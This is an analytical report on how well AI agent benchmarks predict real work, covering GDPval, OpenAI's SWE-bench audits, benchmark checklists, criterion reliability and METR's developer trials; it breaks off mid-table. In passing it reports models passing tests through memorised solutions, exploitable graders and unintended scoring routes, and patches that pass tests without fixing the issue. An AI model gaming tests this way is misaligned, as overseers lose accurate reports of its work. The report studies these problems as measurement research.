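SWE-bench keeps the user's original wording, but GDPval's requests supply the full context. To measure how much this context helps, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, omitting details such as where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Human experts judged GPT-5's work to be worse on the shorter requests, in particular because the model struggled to work out the context. The team used an earlier version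 of the tasks, so the experiment's win rates aren't comparable with GDPval's main results. They also tested only GPT-5, so it's unclear whether other models' work would have worsened as much.

Image editing shows a similar pattern across many more agents. *GoldiBench* (2026) sorts an existing benchmark's tasks for the image editor GIMP by how much the instruction reveals about how to do them, then compares published results for 94 agents. The agents succeeded on 85% of tasks that only required operating the program's interface, but on 39% of edits where the instruction didn't name a tool. The two groups of tasks also differ in other ways, so vague instructions may not explain the whole gap.

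A manager who makes a vague request will often accept several different answers, while a fixed set of tests may accept only one, so vague requests alone don't make a benchmark realistic. The scikit-learn item is harder than the original work because it keeps the vague request but has no one to judge the answer flexibly. GDPval's detailed requests probably make its tasks easier than the work they came from.

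An office worker who gets a vague request can ask someone what it means. If a benchmark gives an agent nobody to ask, the agent has to guess, and the benchmark can't show whether it would have asked a sensible question. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), agents could question a simulated user before starting on an incomplete coding request. When GPT-5 wrote the questions, the agents solved 36.8% of the tasks, which was 88% of the rate they achieved with complete requests. They did equally well when the questions came from a much smaller model, trained to ask relevant questions that a user could answer, which asked an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Asking good questions therefore seems to be a partly separate skill from writing code.

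Some newer benchmarks bring back the other people involved in the work, usually played by AI models. *SWE-Clar* (2026) gives coding agents incomplete requirements from a simulated client, and scores both how well they clarify the requirements and the finished software. *CoworkerBench* (2026) places the agent in a simulated organisation, and human reviewers found the situation realistic in 178 of 198 reviews. In a separate study, professionals took the agent's place, but they all worked in business and financial operations in the US, and the tasks were chosen to need no specialist knowledge. A simulated client is also likely to be more patient and consistent than a real one.

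Real work also allows for second attempts. An agent can usually run its code and correct mistakes during a benchmark task, but once it submits the result, nobody sends it back with comments. GDPval is also one-shot, although Patwardhan and colleagues estimated what would happen if an expert could ask for another version. On average, the expert needs 404 minutes to do a task alone and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes and beats the human version 39% of the time. If the expert tries GPT-5 once and starts from scratch whenever the result isn't good enough, the expected time is

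4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

This makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as working alone. If the expert keeps requesting new versions until one is good enough, the expected time is (4.5 + 109) ÷ 0.39, or about 291 minutes, and the speed-up rises to 1.39. With the older GPT-4o, which wins only 12.5% of the time, the expert works at 0.87 times the normal speed with one attempt and 0.46 times with unlimited attempts, because most of the extra time goes on reviewing bad work. These figures assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues think this assumption underestimates the models, since a professional would adjust the request after seeing what went wrong.

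Designers freeze the systems an agent works with because live ones change. OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer use, included tasks on public websites. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that changes to those sites had since broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the benchmark's Chrome browser section, lowering one leading agent's measured success rate on that section by 28 percentage points.

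A frozen copy avoids this problem but gradually goes out of date. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) found that half the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up, 500-task version of the benchmark, dated from 2020 or earlier. When public tasks never change, AI developers also have years to train on the solutions, intentionally or not.

The last change, keeping only results that a grader can check, affects which work ends up in the benchmark. Brand and Denain point out that SWE-bench favours small, isolated bugs because it requires each pull request to include tests. The human reviewers who produced SWE-bench Verified then removed issues without a clear scope, some of which an engineer could have resolved with more context. Of the 500 remaining tasks, 87% are bug fixes, and the reviewers estimated that around 90% would take an experienced engineer less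 than an hour. Software engineers also decide what to build and how to organise it, but this work rarely comes with a test that only a good answer can pass. Even for a small bug fix, the tests don't measure qualities such as readability, which maintainers consider when they review a patch.

### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

OpenAI has audited versions of SWE-bench three times. In 2024 it had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of the original tasks, with three people checking each. They flagged 38.3% for unclear issue descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other problems, and used 500 of the remainder to make SWE-bench Verified.

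These percentages are deliberately high, because one serious complaint from any of the three reviewers was enough to remove a task. If each reviewer independently objected to 10% of good tasks, the rule would remove 27% of them (1 − 0.9³). Still, the filtering seems to have removed real obstacles. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The new version had a higher share of quick tasks, but that can't explain the whole rise, because average scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty.

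The second audit, described in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and insisted on details that a correct solution didn't need. One task concerned pylint, a program that checks Python code. Its tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that didn't appear in the issue, so a valid solution that used another name would fail.
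- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the agent had no reason to add. One SymPy pull request had fixed three issues. The agent saw only one of them, but the tests covered all three.
- Another 5.1% had other problems.

OpenAI's 59.4% figure covers only tasks that o3 struggled with, which are more likely than the others to be faulty. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark, before counting any flaws in the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit. Brand and Denain had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, after finding 14 invalid tasks among 40 that none of five leading agents had solved. OpenAI's figure is probably more reliable, because more people reviewed each task and another team verified the problems they reported. OpenAI has an interest in the result because it develops some of the models tested on the benchmark, but anyone can check its published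 examples, which come from public repositories.

An agent that solved every task except those 82 would have scored 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%, so the remaining room for improvement was largely in flawed tasks. Some models could pass those anyway because they had seen the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that wasn't in the issue, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or specific wording from some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks.

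That recommendation did not last. In the third audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the 731), and software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Overly strict tests and requests that omitted necessary requirements appeared again. The auditors also found misleading requests and tests that checked too little, so that incomplete work could pass. This is a false pass, a result that the benchmark accepts and the real-world standard would reject.

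The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the others would score only 70%, so at least 10 points of the top score must have come from tasks that OpenAI considers broken, through false passes, lucky guesses about missing requirements or knowledge of the original solutions. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and advised developers to examine their results carefully. It hopes that experienced programmers will write new tasks for testing models.

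OpenAI attributes the repeated failures to the fact that pull requests come out of long exchanges between people, and their tests check one particular change and were never meant to define every acceptable solution. *Benchmark Factory* (2026), which describes an automated way of building coding benchmarks, provides some independent support. Engineers reviewed 58 verdicts from its grader, with only one engineer per task, and called five wrong. In all five, the grader had failed the agent for leaving out details that were in the original change but not in the task description.

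### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Similar faults occur well beyond SWE-bench. Zhu and colleagues studied 17 widely used agent benchmarks and earlier reports of problems, then produced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its three parts cover task validity, outcome validity and reporting.

Task validity means that an agent can solve each task if and only if it has the capability the designers want to measure. The scikit-learn task lacks it, because even an excellent programmer would probably fail. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. The reporting items cover whether the designers publish their data and harness, disclose known flaws, estimate how much those flaws matter, and give the statistical uncertainty of the results.

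Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting. These results show that widely used benchmarks can be flawed, but they don't estimate how common the problems are in agent benchmarks generally, because the team chose benchmarks that were popular and covered a range of skills.

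One of the ten was τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, applies the rules and refuses, but the grader counts the task as a success if the booking data is unchanged. An agent that returns an empty response to every request therefore scores 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scores 35%. According to *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (Kang, 2025), every frontier AI lab has used τ-bench.

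The errors varied widely in size. Faults in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, inflated scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. Faults in KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, inflated them by about 31 points. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them. Zhu and colleagues put the errors at up to 100% in relative terms, which means an agent that succeeds 20% of the time could score 40%.

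The checklist can also help designers repair a benchmark. When the team applied it to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites, they found the grader accepted signs of an attack even when the attack had failed. Fixing this and another fault reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points, and security experts confirmed the improvement.

A benchmark could satisfy the whole checklist and still represent the work badly. Task validity is whether success requires the intended capability, while content validity is whether the job requires that capability under the same conditions. The two can conflict. Zhu and colleagues recommend frozen environments, exact software versions and explicit answer formats, which make a score easier to trust but also make the task less like ordinary work.

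Agents sometimes score points in ways the task's designers didn't intend. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 15 benchmarks. Where they could compare scores with and without an unintended route, the route added between 0.45 and 1.00, on a scale where 1 is full marks.

### The case for simplifying

Despite these problems, clean tasks make it easier to compare models over time. A researcher can give a SWE-bench item to a new model next year and know that the repository, request and tests haven't changed. By contrast, if an agent's success rate on live support tickets rises from 50% to 60%, the agent may have improved or the customers may have had easier problems that month.

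Automatic tests are also cheap to run repeatedly. GDPval's original evaluation needed 1,980 expert comparisons for each model, and each took over an hour on average. Few teams could afford to repeat that for every new version of a model. Even with that much work, the experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

Standard conditions matter too, because the harness can greatly affect the score. Brand and Denain measured 33% on SWE-bench Verified for a version of DeepSeek R1, while its developer reported 57.6% using a different harness. SWE-bench has a separate "Bash Only" leaderboard for comparing the models themselves. A company choosing a finished product may care more about the best combination of model and harness.

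Simple tasks are also useful for finding out why agents fail. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) uses invented bookings, orders and accounts with explicit rules, and describes this as a controlled setting whose findings still need testing in larger production systems. Researchers can add complications back one at a time. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) does this with 69 families of tasks based on real incidents in running software. The environment and the correct action stay the same while the clarity of the instructions varies. Ambiguity about which system the instruction referred to was the main reason agents acted on the wrong one. Logs of real work would rarely allow such a clean comparison, because vague requests and difficult systems often occur together.

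### Which changes affect the order of agents

Some simplifications raise or lower every agent's score but do little harm to comparisons between agents. If 30 of 100 tasks are impossible for everyone, an agent that solves 80% of the other 70 will score 56%, and one that solves 70% of them will score 49%. Both scores underestimate ability, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7, but the better agent still leads. Using only short tasks or giving very clear instructions may raise scores without changing the ranking, as long as all the agents benefit about equally.

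Agents' rankings can change when a flaw helps some agents more than others. Suppose the weaker agent's developer had trained it on the original solutions, so it passes 12 of the 30 "impossible" tasks. Its score rises to 61%, and it overtakes the better agent. Freezing public tasks therefore puts rankings at risk, because newer models have had more opportunity to see the answers. τ-bench's faulty grader similarly ranked an agent that did nothing above one that tried to help.

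Even small grading errors can matter when agents have similar scores. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research that found agents could pass 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks with incorrect patches. Because of such inadequate tests, 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong.

Removing colleagues and vague requests from tasks could also change the ranking of agents, because agents that write equally good code may differ in how well they notice missing information or ask for it. GDPval's experiment tested only one model, so it can't show whether the ranking would change. Limiting agents to one attempt seems less likely to reverse a ranking if better agents also gain more from retrying. In Patwardhan and colleagues' estimates for four OpenAI models, unlimited retries widened the differences in speed but left the order unchanged. But these estimates assume that no model learns from feedback,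 and a model that is unusually good at responding to criticism could move up.

Keeping only checkable results is probably the greatest risk to rankings, because it removes whole aspects of quality on which agents differ. In GDPval's original results, Claude Opus 4.1 came first and did particularly well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 did particularly well on accuracy. A program that checked only the calculations might well have ranked GPT-5 first.

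## Choosing the real outcome a score should predict

Representative tasks and a careful grader don't guarantee that a benchmark's scores predict anything useful. Testing that requires a criterion, meaning the real outcome the scores should predict. *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (National Research Council, 1991), a study of job performance in the US armed forces, describes the difficulty of finding a good one, known as the "criterion problem", as the most fundamental problem in criterion research. In 1949 the psychologist Thorndike called the ideal the "ultimate criterion", meaning the complete final goal of selecting or training someone. For a customer service agent, that might be everything the company gains from it over several years, including the customers who stay because of it. Nobody can measure this directly, so every criterion used in practice is an approximation.

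Jenkins had warned that investigators tend to rely on convenient approximations, and the armed forces long did so. They checked their entrance test against recruits' training grades, which were credible, reasonably reliable and already on file. But the grades came mainly from written tests, so they missed skills such as handling equipment. The forces later started a project to measure performance on the job, partly by having people carry out tasks from their jobs. For AI agents, the equivalent of training grades is often a second benchmark.

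### Candidates for a criterion

The table starts with outcomes that are close to ordinary benchmarking and ends with those closest to the ultimate criterion.

| Criterion | What it costs | When it arrives | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another benchmark | Fees for running the agents | Hours or days | The harness, training on public tasks, faults common to both graders |
| Hidden tasks of the same kind | Writing new tasks and keeping them secret | Days, once the tasks exist | The task format and the grader |
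| Expert judgement | Hours of skilled reviewing | Days or weeks | Reviewers' tastes and their guesses about who did the work |
| Acceptance by a client or maintainer | The time of people with other work to do | Days or months | Backlogs, house rules, attitudes to AI |
| Time or money saved | Paid staff and a comparison without the agent | Months | Users' skill, the choice of tasks |
| Effects on a whole organisation | Access to company records | Months or years | Hiring, demand, delays elsewhere in the business |

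Running a second benchmark to check the first can be cheap. *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark on maintaining industrial equipment, reports that a full run costs $20 to $50. However, two benchmarks can agree because they share the same weaknesses, and they often disagree. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of six varied agent benchmarks in which the correlations between agents' rankings ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. A low correlation doesn't show which benchmark better predicts real work. Hidden tasks are a better check on whether developers have tuned their agents to the published ones, but they are still test questions.

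Expert judgement costs far more. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert's review of one GDPval result costs $86 on average. At that price, GDPval's 1,980 comparisons per model would cost about $170,000, although reviewers probably work faster once they know a task. Expert judgement also produces the GDPval score, so those judgements can't serve as an independent criterion. Expert judgements are more useful for checking a benchmark that a program grades. A maintainer's decision to merge a code change is closer to real use, because the maintainer has to deal with any problems the change causes.

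Criteria measured at the organisational level can lead to very different conclusions from those based on individual output. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed about 300 million work events at 718 companies between January 2021 and March 2026. They compared changes at companies that adopted AI coding tools early with changes at those that adopted them later or not at all. After companies adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The number of finished work items rose only slightly, an increase that was not statistically significant, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than 12%. Code review had become a bottleneck, as reviews took longer and more changes needed revision.

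A benchmark that predicts how much code an agent produces could therefore be a poor guide to how much finished software a company gets. But Chen and Stratton's results can't validate a particular benchmark, because they show one average effect across many tools, models and ways of working. They also depend on the assumption that early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar paths.

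Investigators may also be unable to publish what they find inside a company. When METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so even outcomes close to the ultimate criterion can be hard to interpret.

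### Deficiency and contamination

A criterion is deficient if it leaves out important parts of good work. A company that judges support agents by how many tickets they close will miss customers' problems that come back. A criterion is contaminated if it reflects something other than the agent's work, such as the skill of the person using it.

Lines of code are a criterion with both defects. They don't measure the code's quality, and they rise when an agent writes long-winded code. In METR's 2025 trial of software developers, described below, tasks on which developers could use AI produced 47% more lines of code for each hour that the developers had expected the work to take. An investigator who counted lines would have reported a large gain, even though those tasks took longer to finish. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced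 Open-Source Developer Productivity* that pull request counts have a similar problem, because developers can split the same work into smaller pieces.

Contamination of the outcome measure is most harmful when it is related to the benchmark scores. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching guide from a society of workplace psychologists, describes a supervisor who rates an employee's decisions more highly after learning that the employee got a top test score. The test then appears to predict performance partly because the supervisor knew the score. An engineer who has seen a leaderboard could make the same mistake when reviewing an agent's code.

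The way a company assigns agents to its staff can have the same effect. Suppose two agents are equally good, but the company gives the one with the higher benchmark score to senior staff and the other to junior staff. If senior staff get usable work from 70% of their requests and junior staff from 50%, whichever agent they use, the company's records will show a 20-point lead for the higher-scoring agent. The benchmark will seem to have predicted a difference between the agents that doesn't exist. Assigning the agents at random would remove this bias, although differences between users would still add noise.

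Hiding the agents' names from reviewers helps, but reviewers may still recognise an agent from its output. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from GDPval's files but did not change the style or content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. An expert who recognised a model could have judged it partly on its reputation.

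SIOP's guide lists two more defects, which the psychologists Brogden and Taylor described in 1950. Steps on a rating scale may count the same when their real value differs, as when moving from "unusable" to "usable" adds as much to the score as moving from "good" to "very good". An investigator may also give the parts of a criterion the wrong weights. GDPval's win rate, for example, counts every loss equally. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", but about 3% of ratings were "catastrophic", for work that would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use. A hospital or a bank would care much more about the catastrophic losses.

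### How an unreliable criterion hides a relationship

Even a criterion that covers the right things can be too noisy to reveal a relationship. In this context, reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that comes from real differences between agents, so it runs from 0 to 1. If the errors in the test and the criterion are random and unrelated to each other, the correlation that an investigator can expect to see is

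observed r = true r × √(reliability of test × reliability of criterion)

Suppose that agents' true ability on a benchmark correlates at 0.8 with their true performance at work. If the benchmark has a reliability of 0.9 and the criterion has a reliability of 0.5, the attenuation formula gives an expected correlation between benchmark scores and the criterion of 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.54.

With only a few agents, a drop of that size can make a strong relationship impossible to confirm. For ten agents, the usual 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.54 runs from about −0.14 to 0.87, so the result is compatible with no relationship. The interval around a correlation of 0.8 would run from about 0.34 to 0.95, which is wide but clearly above zero.

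In this example, raising the benchmark's reliability from 0.9 to a perfect 1 would increase the expected correlation only to 0.57. Raising the criterion's reliability from 0.5 to 0.8, perhaps by having several people judge each piece of work, would increase it to 0.68. Benchmark designers often have more control over their own test than over the criterion, but money may be better spent on measuring the criterion more reliably.

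Investigators can also use the formula in reverse to estimate how much noise has weakened a correlation. The National Research Council reports that Marine riflemen's general aptitude scores correlated at 0.51 with a practical test of land navigation and at 0.13 with one of live rifle fire. When the riflemen repeated the practical tests, the reliability was 0.73 for navigation and 0.45 for live fire. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the practical test's reliability gives about 0.60 for navigation and 0.19 for live fire. Noise therefore explains little of the gap, and the aptitude test does seem to predict navigation much better than shooting.

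This correction should accompany the observed correlation, not replace it, because a manager has to make decisions with the noisy measurements they have. The formula also can't fix a biased criterion, such as ratings from reviewers who all prefer polished formatting to correct figures.

### How well graders agree

Expert judgement can be noisy. On GDPval, agreement was 71% between human experts and 66% between OpenAI's automated grader and the experts. Each grader gave a result 1 if the model's version was better, 0 if the human's was better and 0.5 for a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues defined agreement as 1 minus the difference between two grades, averaged over many pairs, so a win and a tie count as half an agreement.

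These percentages include agreement by chance. Two graders who chose a winner by coin toss would agree half the time. If graders rejected 90% of a weak model's work, two graders who picked at random in that proportion would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). This may partly explain why agreement on GDPval was highest for the less capable models, though Patwardhan and colleagues also note that weak work is easier to tell apart from a professional's.

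The automated grader is 5 points behind the experts overall, but its errors may not be random. It is based on GPT-5, and it agreed less with the experts when it graded capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. Such a bias would be contamination, and using the grader more often would not remove it.

Li and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Two experts rated each of 30 PHMForge tasks on a four-point scale, and α was 0.74 for difficulty, 0.78 for realism and 0.82 for the correctness of the reference answers. When Claude Sonnet 4.0 rated the same tasks, its α with the experts' consensus was 0.61. It agreed with them most on correctness (0.71) and least on realism (0.55), which it tended to overrate.

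Patel and colleagues cite the 0.61 as evidence against leaderboards that rely on model judges. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the experts and the model rated the benchmark's tasks, not any agent's work. A model that misjudges how realistic a maintenance question is might still be good at spotting a wrong answer to it.

The attenuation formula requires the reliability of the agents' final criterion scores, so neither GDPval's 71% nor PHMForge's α can be used in it directly. Both figures describe agreement on single items. An agent's average over hundreds of judgements can be stable even if individual judges often disagree, because many of their errors cancel out. GDPval's percentage also includes agreement by chance, and PHMForge's α describes differences between tasks, not between agents. An investigator could get the required reliability by having two separate panels grade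 the same agents' work and correlating the agents' average scores across panels.

Many researchers don't publish even basic figures. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) examined 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the share in the whole field may differ.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

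Time saved is one of the most persuasive criteria because it is close to what an employer wants to know. Becker and colleagues measured it in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. They recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to open-source projects and had worked on them for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

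Each developer listed real tasks, mostly bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because the tasks were fixed in advance, nobody could create an apparent gain by dividing the work differently afterwards. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mainly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long they spent on each task, including time on changes that reviewers asked for.

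The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Becker and colleagues calculated the effect as

effect = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The developers had forecast that AI would reduce task time by 24%. Machine learning experts predicted a 38% reduction and economists 39%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw averages showed a 34% slowdown, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure adjusts for that.

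After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a reasonable idea of which tasks would take longest. But they were wrong about the effect of AI, which is a good reason not to use people's impressions of time saved as a criterion.

Surveys remain attractive because they are quick and cheap. In a survey from May 2026, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the trial was under way, and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the gap between belief and measurement in the trial. The survey may not contradict the trial, which measured speed rather than value and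 involved different people. But METR saw tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were as large as reported.

The trial's result applies to a narrow setting. Becker and colleagues found evidence that AI slowed the developers down partly because they knew their projects well and the projects were large and complex. They thought AI might save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The AI tools used in the trial are also long out of date.

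### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a larger group. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced completion time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

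METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because so many developers were unwilling to work without AI. More developers refused to take part, since they would have had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

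Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. Across all ten tasks, AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer doesn't submit the long task, the trial will measure no saving.

The real bias was probably smaller, because selection seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks. METR still thinks the results are likely to underestimate the time saved. It had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made people less willing to accept tasks without AI. Some participants ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Others reported that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, which completion time doesn't measure.

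METR believes AI was probably saving developers more time by early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because of what the participants said. The trial is very weak evidence for the size of the change. The difference between +19% and −18% may be due to better tools, but it may also be due to which developers returned and which tasks they submitted.

### What a trial can show about a benchmark

A trial like METR's can test a claim about the level of real performance. If a software company argues that high benchmark scores mean its experienced developers will work faster with AI, the slowdown METR found in 2025 is a good reason to doubt it, at least for the tools of that time. Becker and colleagues treat the slowdown as some evidence that AI is less capable in practice than benchmark results may suggest.

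The trial can't show whether a benchmark ranks agents correctly. It compared work with AI to work without it, and the developers chose their own tools, so there are no separate outcomes for each agent to compare with its benchmark score. The trial also measured people working with AI, while most agent benchmarks measure an agent working alone. A benchmark could accurately measure what an agent can do alone even if experienced developers lose time checking its work.

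A newer METR design is better suited to comparing models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Since everyone used AI and did the same task, participants had no reason to hold back the tasks best suited to AI.

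This pilot can show whether a benchmark ranks those two models correctly for that task. It can't produce a meaningful validity coefficient, because the correlation for two models that differ on both measures is always 1 or −1. One programming task is also a very small sample of research work. A fuller study would need perhaps ten models and a range of tasks. The 2025 trial involved about 490 hours of work, or roughly $74,000 at $150 an hour. If each of the ten models needed a similar amount of work, the participants' pay alone would come to about $740,000, and some of the models might be obsolete before the results were ready.

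## Coding tests compared with maintainers' decisions

An easier way to check a benchmark against a real outcome is to keep its tasks and change only how solutions are judged. METR did this for SWE-bench Verified in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, published in March 2026. The benchmark accepts any patch that passes its hidden tests, but in an open-source project a maintainer decides whether to merge it. METR wanted to know whether a model that scores 60% on the benchmark could resolve 60% of such issues in practice.

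### METR's review of 296 patches

METR recruited four active maintainers by email: two from scikit-learn, one from the testing tool pytest and one from the documentation generator Sphinx. Their projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The patches came from earlier runs by the research group Epoch AI with five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The models' pass rates on the 95 issues were close to those on all 500, so the sample doesn't seem unusually easy or hard.

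The maintainers saw each patch as a pull request in a private copy of the project, in its historical state, and decided whether to accept it or request changes. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it. For each rejection, the maintainers gave the main reason, and they also estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. Of the 296 AI patches, 265 had passed the hidden tests, and these form the main comparison. METR assumed that the maintainers would have rejected any patch that failed the tests, and used the other 31 to check this assumption.

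METR also included 47 "golden patches", the human-written fixes that these projects had merged. The maintainers, who didn't know which patches these were, accepted only about 68% of them. But they rated around 85% of them as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable, so much of the disagreement with the original merge decisions was probably about small changes.

### Correcting for strict reviewers

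If maintainers turn down a third of the fixes that their own projects once merged, a model's low merge rate may partly reflect the reviewers. METR therefore reports merge rates relative to the human baseline:

corrected merge rate = raw merge rate ÷ acceptance rate for golden patches

Suppose the maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the issues. Dividing 34% by 68% gives a corrected rate of 50%. This correction doesn't change the test scores, because every golden patch passes the tests.

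After this correction, the models' test scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than their merge rates, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that the five models' test scores averaged roughly 58%, and that their merge rates averaged roughly 23% before the correction and 33% after it.

Dividing by 68% gives the right answer if maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch. If they accepted one in ten of the bad patches that passed the tests, the corrected average would be about 29% instead of 33%. The correction also assumes that all the golden patches are still good enough to merge. If the maintainers rejected some of them for good reasons, such as higher standards than when the patches were first merged, the corrected average is too high.

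The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The benchmark would overstate the merge rate by an average of about 16 points if the baseline were 55%, and by about 30 points if it were 81%.

The raw rate is more useful to a maintainer who wants to know how many of an agent's first attempts would be ready to merge. The corrected rate compares the agent's work with human work judged by the same reviewers. That comparison is still uneven because human developers can usually revise their patches after comments, while the models had one attempt.

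### Good patches that failed, and bad ones that passed

The 31 test-failing patches covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid patch. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%, and METR hadn't chosen the patches at random. OpenAI found many overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified, but it audited tasks that a strong model kept failing, whereas the older models in METR's study failed many tasks because their code was wrong. Even if 19% of the failed patches were good, accepting them would add only about 8 percentage points to the average merge rate.

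Rejections of patches that passed the tests ranged from poor style to code that didn't fix the issue. The mix changed from model to model:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without properly solving the problem.
- Claude Opus 4 had a merge rate only slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. However, many issues moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality.
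- Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality.
- GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models in code quality.

These changes matter because a merge rate counts a working but clumsy fix as a failure, just like a useless one. Opus 4 made more progress than its merge rate shows.

### The right level and the right order

METR's results are strong evidence that the absolute level of SWE-bench Verified scores is wrong, but much weaker evidence about whether the scores rank models correctly. The correction for strict reviewers can't help check the ranking, because it divides every model's merge rate by the same number, which leaves the order unchanged.

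METR also estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which it succeeds half the time.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
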